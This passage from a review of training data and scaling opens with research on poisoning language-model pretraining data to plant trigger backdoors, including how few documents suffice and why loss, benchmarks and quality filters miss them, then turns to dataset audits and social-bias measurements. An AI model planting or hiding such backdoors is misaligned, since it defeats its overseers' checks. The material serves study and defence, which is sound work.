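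About 250 malicious documents were enough for the attack to succeed at every model size, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success had depended on the malicious share of training tokens, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Dilution seems plausible because it works when good and bad text give competing answers to the same question. If a few pages give the wrong boiling point for a liquid and thousands give the right one, the model will normally learn the right one. But clean text that never contains the trigger phrase gives the model no evidence against the planted behaviour. Ru and colleagues explained the mild effect of random noise in a similar way. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any weakening of the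 planted behaviour by the additional clean text.

Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. In Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later stages of training, though other researchers have had mixed results. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends such tests to several later stages, in models of up to four billion parameters.

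The finding may not apply to ordinary misinformation. The false medical claims in the *Nature Medicine* study, for example, had no secret trigger and were contradicted by correct statements, so their share of the data could matter more.

Neither loss nor benchmarks would have exposed these backdoors. On eight standard tests, a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the language-switching backdoor scored within one percentage point of the same model without it. Held-out text would almost never contain the trigger, so average loss would hardly change either. Quality filtering may not help much, because *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that planted web text can pass the filters used to build popular training sets.

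Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset), malicious examples that had little or no effect alone sometimes created a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same task. If every example contains both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour, the model may associate the behaviour with the task in general. Clean examples without the trigger help the model associate the behaviour with the trigger instead. For a dataset of fixed size, the effect was strongest at intermediate proportions of malicious examples and almost disappeared when the examples were all clean or all malicious. Adding unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor but did not fully remove it.

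## Audits of what larger datasets contain

Training data can change a model's behaviour while barely changing its loss, so researchers also inspect datasets directly, in dataset audits. Audits have found a higher share of hateful text in a larger dataset than in a smaller one from the same builders. But the builders had also loosened their filter for the larger dataset, so it is hard to attribute the increase to size alone.

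### How an audit works

Because nobody can read billions of documents, auditors draw a random sample, score each item for harmful content with a classifier, and count the items that score above a threshold. With a lower threshold, they catch more harmful items but also flag more harmless ones.

Sampling error is easy to calculate and usually small when the sample has millions of items. Classifier error is harder to judge, especially for rare content. If 0.3% of captions are hateful, and a classifier catches 80% of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless captions, it will flag about 0.34% of all captions. That is close to the true share, but almost 30% of the flagged captions will be harmless. If another dataset has more harmless captions of the kind that confuse the classifier, the measured rate will rise even if hateful captions are no more common.

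Audit results also depend on how harmful content is defined. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 audit that found hate speech on 2% to 6% of Common Crawl pages and sexually explicit content on about 2%. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) classified 2.2% of Common Crawl pages as sexually harmful but only 0.2% as promoting hate or violence. The audits nearly agree on sexual content but differ at least tenfold on hate. The 2021 audit relied on keywords, while Mendu and colleagues put news reports and other neutral discussion of hatred in a separate category.

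### Hateful captions in two LAION datasets

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared LAION-400M with the 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B. They took 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files in the smaller dataset and each of the 128 in the larger, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million.

They scored the captions with pysentimiento, an open-source classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism. It gives each caption three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets a particular person or group, and that it is aggressive. They then calculated a hate-content rate:

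hate-content rate = 100 × (captions scoring above the threshold) / (captions sampled)

With a threshold of 0.5 on any of the three scores, the rate was 0.298% for the smaller dataset and 0.344% for the larger, a difference of 46 captions per 100,000. The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold.

The study reports this as an increase of nearly 12%. That estimate is cautious because it compares the top of the 95% confidence interval for the smaller dataset with the bottom of the interval for the larger one. The best estimates differ by about 15%.

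| Values compared | LAION-400M | LAION-5B, English part | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published comparison | 0.304% (upper bound) | 0.341% (lower bound) | 12% |
| Best estimates | 0.298% | 0.344% | 15% |
| Widest gap between the intervals | 0.292% (lower bound) | 0.347% (upper bound) | 19% |

These intervals cover only sampling error. A comparison of the individual files also showed that the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance, but neither calculation tests whether the classifier scores captions correctly. Birhane and colleagues printed sample captions in an earlier version of the study. One, a joke asking a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to count towards the rate. A T-shirt slogan scored 0.559 for targeting someone. Other examples are plainly violent and sexual.

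False alarms could exaggerate or hide a real increase. If they made up 0.1 percentage points of both rates, the share of truly hateful captions would have risen by 23%. If the larger dataset had more joke T-shirts, part of the measured rise would be spurious. Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with other classifiers.

The audit also showed that screening images is a poor way to remove hateful captions. About 6% of the captions on images that LAION's classifier marked as unsafe were hateful, compared with 0.24% of the rest. But few images were marked unsafe, so removing them all would leave roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions.

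### Size and selection changed together

A larger random sample from the same source contains more hateful captions, but the expected share stays the same. LAION-400M has about 1.2 million flagged captions. At the same rate, the larger dataset's 2.32 billion captions would include about 6.9 million flagged ones, but at the measured rate they include about 8.0 million. Size alone therefore explains most of the increase, but not the remaining 1.1 million or so.

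One possible cause is that LAION lowered its filter's minimum similarity between image and caption from 0.30 to 0.28. This threshold strongly affects what enters a dataset. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of filtering image-caption data, kept only 7.4% of candidate image-caption pairs when it combined a threshold of 0.28 with an English-language filter. An insult or political slogan may describe its picture less literally than a product name does, so a lower threshold could plausibly admit more such captions.

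The newly admitted pairs would not have to be much worse than the rest to produce the rise. Assuming the rest kept the old rate, the new pairs would need a rate of 0.39% if they made up half of the larger dataset, or 0.48% if they made up a quarter.

Birhane and colleagues mention the lower threshold as a possible cause of the rise. They also suggest that LAION's software may have drawn more heavily on poor parts of Common Crawl as the dataset grew. Because LAION published the similarity score of every pair, an auditor could test the first explanation by dropping the pairs below 0.30 from the larger dataset and recalculating the rate to see how much of the rise remained. The study does not report this comparison.

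LAION's larger dataset had a higher measured rate of hateful captions than its smaller one. This does not establish the study's broader claim that "scale exacerbates hateful content", because two datasets built under different rules are not enough to show a general relationship between size and hateful content.

Changes in how data is selected limit what scaling laws can predict about real datasets. The 2020 experiments kept the selection rule fixed, but LAION changed its rule as its dataset grew. Data admitted under a new rule may differ in social content, and models trained on it may follow a different loss curve.

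Changes in measurement can also look like changes in content. Schuhmann and colleagues reported that less than 1% of the images in LAION-400M were unsafe for work, and later reported 3% for LAION-5B. They had switched to a new image classifier, so the two figures do not show that the share tripled.

### Faces in LAION-5B

*Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, June 2026) examined who appears in the dataset's images. LAION distributes links rather than images, and many links no longer work. The researchers retrieved 464,161 images from about one million links in a cleaned version of the dataset and found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. They estimated age, gender and race with two classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace.

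Both classifiers found that men, white people and adults aged 20 to 39 were overrepresented. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces. Women were relatively common among the younger faces and men among the older ones. A third classifier linked anger more often with men and happiness more often with women. The English and multilingual parts of the dataset had similar profiles, so adding other languages had done little to balance it.

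The exact proportions are uncertain because they depend heavily on the classifier. The estimated share of men was 57% to 61% with FairFace but above 70% with DeepFace, a gap far larger than the calculated margin of error of about half a percentage point. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also warn that both classifiers may share biases and that an unbalanced dataset does not translate directly into a biased model. The two parts they compared are about the same size, so their results do not show whether the imbalance worsened as the dataset grew.

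*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) provides labels for every detected person in the full dataset rather than in a sample. Researchers can use these to study rare combinations of people and captions that a sample might miss.

### Child abuse images and the cleaned release

Some content is unacceptable in any amount. In December 2023, Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, reported many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The researchers mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images, called hashes, with databases kept by child-protection organisations. According to the observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they did not view any abuse content.

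LAION withdrew the dataset at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) reports that it checked the dataset against more than 16 million hashes and removed 2,236 links, including 1,008 from the Stanford report. Many of the links were probably dead, so LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound. That bound covers only material already known to its partner organisations, because a list of known hashes cannot identify a new image. Thiel had also found new candidates that outside parties later verified.

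The removed links made up about 0.00004% of the dataset. A random sample of one million links would contain 0.4 of them on average, so an ordinary audit would probably find none. LAION had filtered for illegal images before the original release, and it concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough. It now recommends that dataset builders also check their data against lists from expert organisations.

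Later dataset builders have added further checks. *MONET* (2026) describes an image-caption dataset that draws partly on LAION's English pairs. Its builders kept only the LAION images that also appear in the cleaned release, then removed every image from the whole pool that any of three unsafe-content classifiers flagged. Using three classifiers misses fewer harmful images than using one, but discards more harmless ones. Together, the safety steps removed 2.1% of the images and left 118.6 million.

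Altemir Marinas and colleagues made 1.5 terabytes of web pages in four languages fully searchable, and every query took less than two seconds. An auditor can use such an index to find a rare phrase that a sample would miss, but has to know what to search for.

### Harmful pages in web text

Mendu and colleagues examined a million pages each from raw Common Crawl, C4 and the larger filtered collection FineWeb. In all three, they used GPT-4o to separate "toxic" pages, which promote harm, from "topical" pages, which discuss it neutrally. Their self-harm category includes extreme dieting and drug abuse.

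| Collection | Toxic, all kinds | Sexual | Hate and violence | Self-harm | Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

Both filtered collections have much less sexual material than Common Crawl, but no less hateful material. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower levels of toxic content to filters for sexual and hateful keywords, but a page can express contempt for a group without using any listed word. Filtering also removes many shopping pages, so the proportion of hateful pages can rise even if none are added.

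The small differences in hate are uncertain. Among 491 pages labelled by experts, the method found only 61% of those that promoted hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged as such were false alarms. It did better on toxic pages overall, finding 79% of them, and 13% of the pages it flagged were false alarms.

### Filters that remove minority writing

Stricter filtering can reduce abusive text, but it can also remove text written by people who are often targets of abuse. Dodge and colleagues showed in 2021 that the list of banned words used to build C4 disproportionately removed text in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2022 that quality filters can disfavour writing by minority groups.

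*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 12 text collections. For C4, the word list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that a classifier identified as African American Language. It also changed which grammatical features were most common in the remaining text. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep the mainstream English associated with white Americans than African American Language, especially in text from social media or song lyrics.

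The share of African American Language does not simply rise or fall with a collection's size.

| Collection | Documents | Share identified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb | 48.6 billion | about 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

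RefinedWeb and RedPajama have the same number of documents, but the share in RefinedWeb is about 17 times as high. Their filters may explain much of the gap. RedPajama's builders used a classifier that favours pages resembling those Wikipedia cites, while RefinedWeb's builders relied on rules about length, repetition and symbols. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as highly educational, and its share is about one-thirtieth of FineWeb's, which is already small.

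These percentages probably include many misclassified texts. When native speakers checked texts from C4, they found features of African American Language in 45% of those the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those at 0.9 or above. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The true shares could be even smaller, unless the classifier also missed many genuine examples.

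In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten common quality and language filters on pages from 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. They tested a different page from each site and compared which pages the filters kept. DeepMind's rules for Gopher removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but 19% from sites about law. The rates varied less by region, from 26% in northern Europe to 31% in eastern Asia.

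Some of these differences arose because many of the fashion and shop pages consisted of product names and specifications, which are of little use to a language model. But a filter that removes more pages on certain subjects also removes more pages by the people who write about them. The rules removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. Language filters can also discard English pages from countries where English is not the main language, because they treat each page as being in a single language.

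Removing abusive text from a dataset can worsen underrepresentation. Birhane and colleagues cite evidence that classifiers trained on common hate-speech datasets are substantially more likely to flag tweets in African American English as abusive. Anyone who cleans a dataset with such a classifier could therefore remove more African American English along with the hate speech, and would need to audit the discarded text to find out.

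## Measurements of social bias in models of different scale

Auditing a dataset shows what it contains but not how a model trained on it will behave, so researchers also test models of different scales for social bias. Some measures of bias rise with scale, some fall, and some show no trend, partly because the tests use different definitions of bias.

Increasing model size can also affect social bias differently from increasing dataset size. A larger model has more capacity to learn whatever associations its training data contains, while a larger dataset may contain different associations, especially if its builders changed how they selected the data. Few studies vary only model size or only dataset size.

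### One design trained on two LAION datasets

After auditing LAION's captions, Birhane and colleagues compared two versions of ViT-L-14, a CLIP model with 428 million parameters. One was trained on LAION-400M and the other on the 2.32 billion English image-caption pairs in LAION-5B.

The test images came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people who consented, were paid and stated their own race and gender. All of them wear the same grey T-shirt against a plain white background, and the researchers used only portraits with neutral expressions. For each portrait, the model chose among eight captions of the form "a photo of a criminal". The labels were "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". All but "human being" came from a bias test that OpenAI had published with the original CLIP.

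| Measure | 400 million pairs | 2.32 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 73.9% | 75.4% |
| All faces labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |

The number of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 13 to 72 out of 93. The ImageNet score, which does not measure this kind of labelling, improved by 1.5 points.

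The forced choice makes the numbers hard to interpret. The model could not answer "man", "woman" or "person in a grey T-shirt", and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". A low share for that label therefore doesn't show that the model would describe people offensively if it had ordinary alternatives. The forced choice is a weaker explanation for the differences between groups, since every face had the same eight options.

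The test also magnifies small changes. The model picks the caption most similar to the image, however narrow the margin. It multiplies each similarity by 100 before computing scores, so an advantage of 0.01 makes one label's score about 2.7 times another's. The average score for "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65, which for a single face would take a shift of only about 0.02 in similarity relative to the other labels. Because the portraits are so alike, a small shift can change the top label for dozens of them.

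The two versions differed in more than dataset size. LAION had loosened its filter for the larger dataset, and the names of the model files suggest that the second model was trained for longer. The first model made 32 passes over its 400 million pairs, or about 13 billion pairs in total, and the second processed about 32 billion.

### The same test on smaller models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. These were saved versions of only five designs, some from the same training run, one pass through the data apart. Three designs had versions trained on each dataset, so the study contains three comparisons of dataset size. ViT-B-16 and ViT-B-32 have about 150 million parameters each, roughly a third as many as ViT-L-14. The table shows the share of faces labelled "criminal" with the smaller dataset and then with the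 larger one.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |

For Black and Latino men, the larger dataset lowered the rate in both smaller models and raised it sharply in the largest. With only one large model, nobody can tell whether the reversal comes from the number of parameters or from something else about its design or training.

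The gap between groups did not always shrink when the rates fell. In ViT-B-32, the rate fell by 20 points for Black men and by 56 for white men, so the gap between them grew from 10 points to 46. It also grew in ViT-L-14, from 4 points to 16, and narrowed slightly in ViT-B-16, from 26 to 23. Two of the three designs therefore improved with more data if bias is defined as the rate of offensive labels, but two of the three got worse if it is defined as the gap between Black and white men.

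Another chart in the study shows which labels "criminal" replaced. In ViT-L-14, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65 and the share labelled "human being" rose by 1. The larger dataset mostly led the model to swap one offensive label for another. The halving of "human being" across all faces came mainly from women's faces. It became 56 points less common for white women and 41 points less common for Latina women, but 50 points more common for Asian men.

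Some of the figures depend on which model versions the researchers pooled. For Black women in ViT-B-16, the rates fall by 11 points in the table but rise by almost 10 in the other chart, probably because the table includes a ViT-B-16 variant that has no version trained on the larger dataset.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels, caption wording or model design could easily reverse their results, and that they had no control over batch size or training length. They still attribute the harm to dataset scaling because they found it with standard settings and a carefully controlled set of faces. Using standard settings protects well against picking a favourable test, but it can't separate the effect of the number of pairs from the effects of other differences between the training runs.

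### Impressions, associations and shortcuts

People judge strangers by their faces, even on traits that no photograph can show. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) compared the output of 43 CLIP models with human ratings from the One Million Impressions dataset to test whether the models had learned such impressions. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, the more the human raters agreed about a trait, the more closely the models reproduced their impressions.

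Human-like impressions of trustworthiness and sexuality appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Dataset size also predicted how closely the overall structure of a model's impressions resembled that of human impressions. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that a model that more closely fits uncurated cultural data also reproduces subtler prejudices. This is plausible, since a widely shared prejudice is a regularity in the data. However, if only one dataset produces an effect, its contents may matter as much as its size.

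A broader survey found no effect of size. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, gave 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models with between about 100 million and 5 billion parameters. Each test compares two groups, such as European Americans and African Americans. For every image or phrase w that represents a group, the researchers calculate s(w), its average similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The bias score is then:

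d = (mean of s for the first group − mean of s for the second group) / standard deviation of s

In a regression on all 3,406 scores, neither the number of parameters nor the number of training pairs had a significant effect. The choice of dataset mattered much more. Models trained on LAION's datasets scored 0.33 higher than models trained on Conceptual 12M, whose builders had replaced people's names with a generic word. Models trained on DFN, which a neural network had filtered for quality, scored 0.61 higher than the Conceptual 12M models. Berg and colleagues had earlier compared nine models and linked larger datasets to less bias, but Ghate and colleagues did not find this link in their larger sample. Their regression may have missed a modest effect of dataset size, because it controls for the data's source and each source comes in only a few sizes.

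One of the DFN datasets does best on a different measure. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models for shortcuts, which are misleading cues that a model uses in place of the right ones. In one test, the model classifies celebrities' hair as blond or not blond. Few of the blond celebrities are men, so a model that relies on gender will often misclassify blond men. A model's score is its accuracy on the group it classifies worst. Models trained on the larger DFN dataset averaged 86%, the highest of any dataset with at least three models, but those trained on the smaller one averaged 73%. A model can recognise blond men well and still associate some groups with unpleasant things, because the two tests measure different behaviour.

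Sarridis and colleagues also isolated model size better than most studies do. They found 11 sets of models that share training data, image resolution and model family and differ only in size, which gave 26 comparisons. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them, by 2.6 points on average. On the hair test, the larger model did worse in 16 of the 26, with an average change of −0.6 points. A harder test uses pictures of cars with two misleading cues, such as a city street and a traffic light in a picture of a pickup truck. On that test, the larger model did better in 12 comparisons and worse in 13, with an average change of −4.2 points.

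Whether scores rose or fell with model size depended on the model family and its training data. On the hair test, CLIP models trained on LAION's English image-text pairs improved from 83% at the smallest size to 88% at the largest. CLIP models of the same sizes trained on another dataset from Common Crawl fell from 84% to 79%. On the car test, Google's SigLIP 2 models fell from 82% to 34% at the middle size, then recovered to 50% at the largest.

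Dataset size correlated with these scores more consistently than the number of parameters did. Across all 194 models, its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.57 on the hair test and 0.41 on the car test, compared with 0.48 and 0.05 for the number of parameters. But the models were trained on very different collections of data. Those trained on LAION-400M averaged 79% on the hair test and those trained on LAION's 2.32 billion English pairs averaged 76%, so a larger dataset from the same builders did not clearly help.

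### Explicit and implicit stereotypes in language models

People who say they hold no prejudice may still associate one group with careers and another with family. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for a similar gap between stated and implicit bias in language models. The implicit test gives the model a sentence with two blanks, such as "___ relates to career as ___ relates to family", and ten names, five from each of two groups. The model fills each blank with a name, and the answer counts as stereotyped only if both names fit the stereotype. In the explicit test, the sentence names the groups, and the model rates its agreement on a five-point scale. Each test's score is the share of stereotyped answers, from 0 to 1.

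Researchers tested base versions of Meta's Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for explicit and implicit bias. As the models and their training sets grew, explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose. The largest model scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one.

Some of this divergence may arise because larger models are better at taking the tests. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would score about 0.28 on the implicit test, and one that picked a rating at random would score 0.40 on the explicit test, because two of the five ratings count as agreement. If the smallest models answer almost at random, any model that understands the tasks and knows the stereotypes, but rejects them when asked directly, will score lower than they do on the explicit test and higher on the implicit test. The large model's implicit score would still reflect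 a real stereotype, but the small model's lower score would mean only that it had not learned enough to express one.

Later training does not always lower explicit bias. When Zhao and colleagues trained the models with one and three billion parameters to prefer harmless answers, explicit bias fell almost to zero and implicit bias hardly changed. But Meta's instruction-tuned version of the largest model averaged 0.21 on the explicit test across six kinds of stereotype, well above the base version's 0.03. Its implicit average was 0.68, similar to the base version's.

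### Ambiguous questions and the option to abstain

Many studies use BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions on short stories about two people from different groups. In the ambiguous version, nothing in the story shows which of them is, for example, bad at mathematics, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other version, the story includes the answer.

Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues (2025), in *EsBBQ and CaBBQ*, adapted the test to Spanish and Catalan and to stereotypes common in Spain, partly by using a public survey. Each version has 27,320 questions. They tested models with 1 billion to 13 billion parameters. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. Average bias was positive for every model and generally rose with size, more clearly in base models than in instruction-tuned ones.

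A model can score low on this scale even if it understands the questions poorly. In an invented example, a small model guesses on 100 ambiguous questions and gives 33 stereotyped answers, 33 opposite ones and 34 "unknown", so its bias score is 0. A larger model gives 30 stereotyped answers, 10 opposite ones and 60 "unknown". It scores 0.20, although it gives more correct answers and fewer stereotyped ones.

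Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues give the same warning about their small models, which also did badly when the story contained the answer. But among the base models, the larger ones were often worse at recognising ambiguous questions. EuroLLM, for instance, chose "unknown" much less often with nine billion parameters than with 1.7 billion, and its bias score was higher. These larger models guessed more often when the story gave too little information, and their guesses leaned towards stereotypes.

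In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) ran the original English test, with 58,492 questions, on three model families. Accuracy rose with size in all three, from 49% to 89% between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and from 39% to 92% for Gemma 3, but bias followed no simple trend. Accuracy in SmolLM2, the smallest family, rose only from 32% to 43%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so SmolLM2's bias scores are weak evidence of how a competent model would behave.

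They also compressed each model by storing its numbers less precisely, which changes neither the number of parameters nor the training data. In one version of SmolLM2, biased answers fell by 15 points while accuracy stayed near 43%. The compressed model answered "unknown" much more often, even when the story gave the answer. Of the 26 compressed models with fewer biased answers, 20 also answered "unknown" more often when they should have given an answer. The effect of compression also depended on the wording of the prompt, and biased answers changed in the same direction under all five prompts in only 14 of 50 cases. Since compression alone can change a bias score this much, a difference of a few points between two model sizes is weak evidence of a trend.

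### Judging people separately or against each other

The form of the question can determine whether bias appears to grow with model size. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school that needs a mathematics teacher. A researcher can ask a model whether the school should hire Mary and, separately, whether it should hire James, or ask which of the two it should hire. Neither version mentions their qualifications.

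Marcuzzi and colleagues converted five benchmarks on gender, race and religion into two forms, one with separate questions and one with a direct comparison. They measured bias as the difference between the model's probabilities of favouring each side, so 0 means equal treatment and 1 a complete preference. On a test of gender stereotypes drawn from Reddit, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.13 with separate questions and 0.75 with a direct comparison.

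They then correlated the size of the preference with the number of parameters in 12 models.

| Form of the question | Tests where bias rose significantly with size | Correlations for gender |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 9 of 15 | 0.20 to 0.82 |
| Separate questions | 1 of 15 | −0.35 to 0.68 |

With 15 tests and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result, so the separate questions give almost no evidence of a trend. The direct comparisons give much more evidence, but some of the 12 models belong to the same family, so they are not fully independent observations.

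A stronger preference doesn't always favour the group with more power. The highest correlation between model size and unequal treatment of men and women, 0.82, came from a test that offers people some advantage, and there the models mostly favoured women. This result therefore doesn't show that prejudice against women grows with model size.

Marcuzzi and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more stereotypes and are also better at reasoning about which option to choose. Models showed much weaker preferences in direct comparisons when asked to answer immediately instead of reasoning step by step. The Llama model's score on the Reddit test fell from 0.75 to 0.22. The effect of size may therefore come partly from larger models' better reasoning.

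When "prefer not to answer" was added as an option, models used it often on some tests, but when they chose a person, the choice usually remained skewed. Context helped more, and the two forms gave similar results when the text contained enough information to settle the question.

The implicit test of Zhao and colleagues also makes a model choose between names from two groups, and larger models again showed more bias. Both studies suggest that bias grows with size mainly when a model has to choose between people without relevant information. EsBBQ offers a similar choice but allows "unknown" as an answer, and it shows a similar rise in bias. Paxton and colleagues used much the same kind of question but found no simple trend in biased answers.

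### Size, data and later training in released models

All these comparisons of scale use models that someone else built and released. Companies change several things between releases, and their effects are hard to separate, as with the Llama models.

| Generation | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 2 trillion |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion |
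| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15 trillion |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 and 3 billion | 9 trillion |

The 405-billion-parameter model has nearly six times as many parameters as the largest Llama 2 model, and its training set was 7.5 times as large. If it is more biased, either change could be responsible. Comparing models within Llama 2 holds the training data fixed and gives a fairer test of size, though with only three models. Comparing the two 70-billion-parameter models holds size fixed, but between generations Meta changed how it selected text as well as how much it used, so any difference in bias would combine both effects.

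Instruction tuning also makes it harder to isolate the effect of scale on bias. Developers train models to refuse some requests, avoid offence and reason before answering, and may use different methods for small and large models. A larger model could have learned more stereotypes from its data but produce fewer of them because its developer put more effort into suppressing them.

To separate these causes, a researcher could draw random samples of several sizes from one collection, to keep the selection rule the same, and train models of several sizes on each sample. Kaplan and colleagues did something close to this for loss in 2020. For bias, each combination of model size and sample size would need several runs with different random starting points, because the scores are noisy. The researcher would also have to check that the smallest models understand the questions, and use more than one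 test, since people may disagree about which measure of bias is right. None of the studies discussed here trained such a set of models.

The existing evidence shows that scale does not reliably remove bias. In closely matched comparisons, larger image-text models recognised objects better in 25 of 26 cases but did no better for the group they served worst. However, the evidence does not establish a law by which bias grows with dataset size. The strongest example, the fivefold rise in the rate for Black men in ViT-L-14, comes from one model design, and the rate fell in the other two designs tested on the same datasets.

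A bias test on a small model may not predict the result for a large one, even if the small model's loss curve predicts the large model's loss. Developers therefore need to test the large model itself, with questions in the form that users will ask. If the model will rank job applicants, the test also needs to have it compare them, because it might treat each applicant fairly when assessing them alone and still favour one group when it has to choose.

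## The argument that one average score cannot speak for everyone

Bias tests can disagree about whether a larger model is fairer, because they define bias differently. Diaz and Madaio use such disagreements to support a broader objection to scaling laws. They argue that people cite the laws as evidence that models are getting better for everyone, when the laws show only that one score improves on one sample of text.

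### From a score to a claim about quality

The argument starts with the difficulty of measuring quality. A typing assistant is good if it helps people write what they want, but developers can't observe that directly. They can measure how many suggestions users accept, how many edits users make or how long users take. Each measure is a proxy for quality and can mislead, since a user in a hurry may accept a suggestion that is only tolerable. Diaz and Madaio write μ* for the quality a population of users actually gets and μ for the score a researcher computes on a sample. A scaling law describes μ, but the claim that more data makes a better model is about μ*.

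They then argue in four steps:

1. A score depends on whose text or judgements the evaluation set contains.
2. A larger evaluation set contains more communities.
3. Communities can disagree about what counts as good output.
4. The risk that a single score misjudges quality for some community therefore grows with the data.

The third step has good support. Diaz and Madaio cite studies in which annotators from different demographic groups disagreed about which posts were hateful. They also cite a survey covering 233 countries and territories, in which views on whom a self-driving car should spare varied by culture.

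The second step is true but proves less than it seems to. If a community writes 0.1% of all documents, a random sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including any of its work, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes some. But the community's expected share is 0.1% in both samples, so the average score should hardly change. *Paloma* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for measuring loss on many kinds of text, reports that larger samples of C4 made the average steadier but changed its value little.

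The fourth step is therefore most convincing for a product whose user base is expanding. Early users tend to resemble one another and later ones come from other groups, so the population changes as it grows. In a laboratory, by contrast, researchers usually keep the validation set fixed while the training set grows.

Diaz and Madaio propose adding the size of the evaluation set as a third axis, alongside performance and the size of the training set. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) comes close to testing this. It varies the number of questions used to test whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. As the number of questions grew, accuracy rose slightly in some languages, stayed flat in some and fell in others. A small test can therefore misrepresent a model's ability in a particular language. But the study marked every answer by the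 same rule, so its results can't show whether communities disagree about quality.

### An average that improves while a group does worse

The argument contains two claims that need different evidence. The weaker claim is that the average score can improve while some group gets a worse model. In an invented example, 95% of the test text comes from one group.

| | Share of test text | Loss of the old model | Loss of the new model |
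|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 95% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Smaller group | 5% | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Average | | 3.025 | 2.76 |

The new model typically gives the correct token in the smaller group's text a third less probability than the old model did, yet the average loss falls by more than a quarter of a nat. The average would get worse only if the smaller group's loss rose above 9.2, approaching the loss from random guessing.

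Such a reversal could happen if a developer reduced the group's share of the training mixture. It could also happen if a model of fixed size were trained on more languages, leaving less capacity for each. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, and it tends to be worst for languages with little text. In a milder and probably more common case, both groups' losses fall but the gap between them grows.

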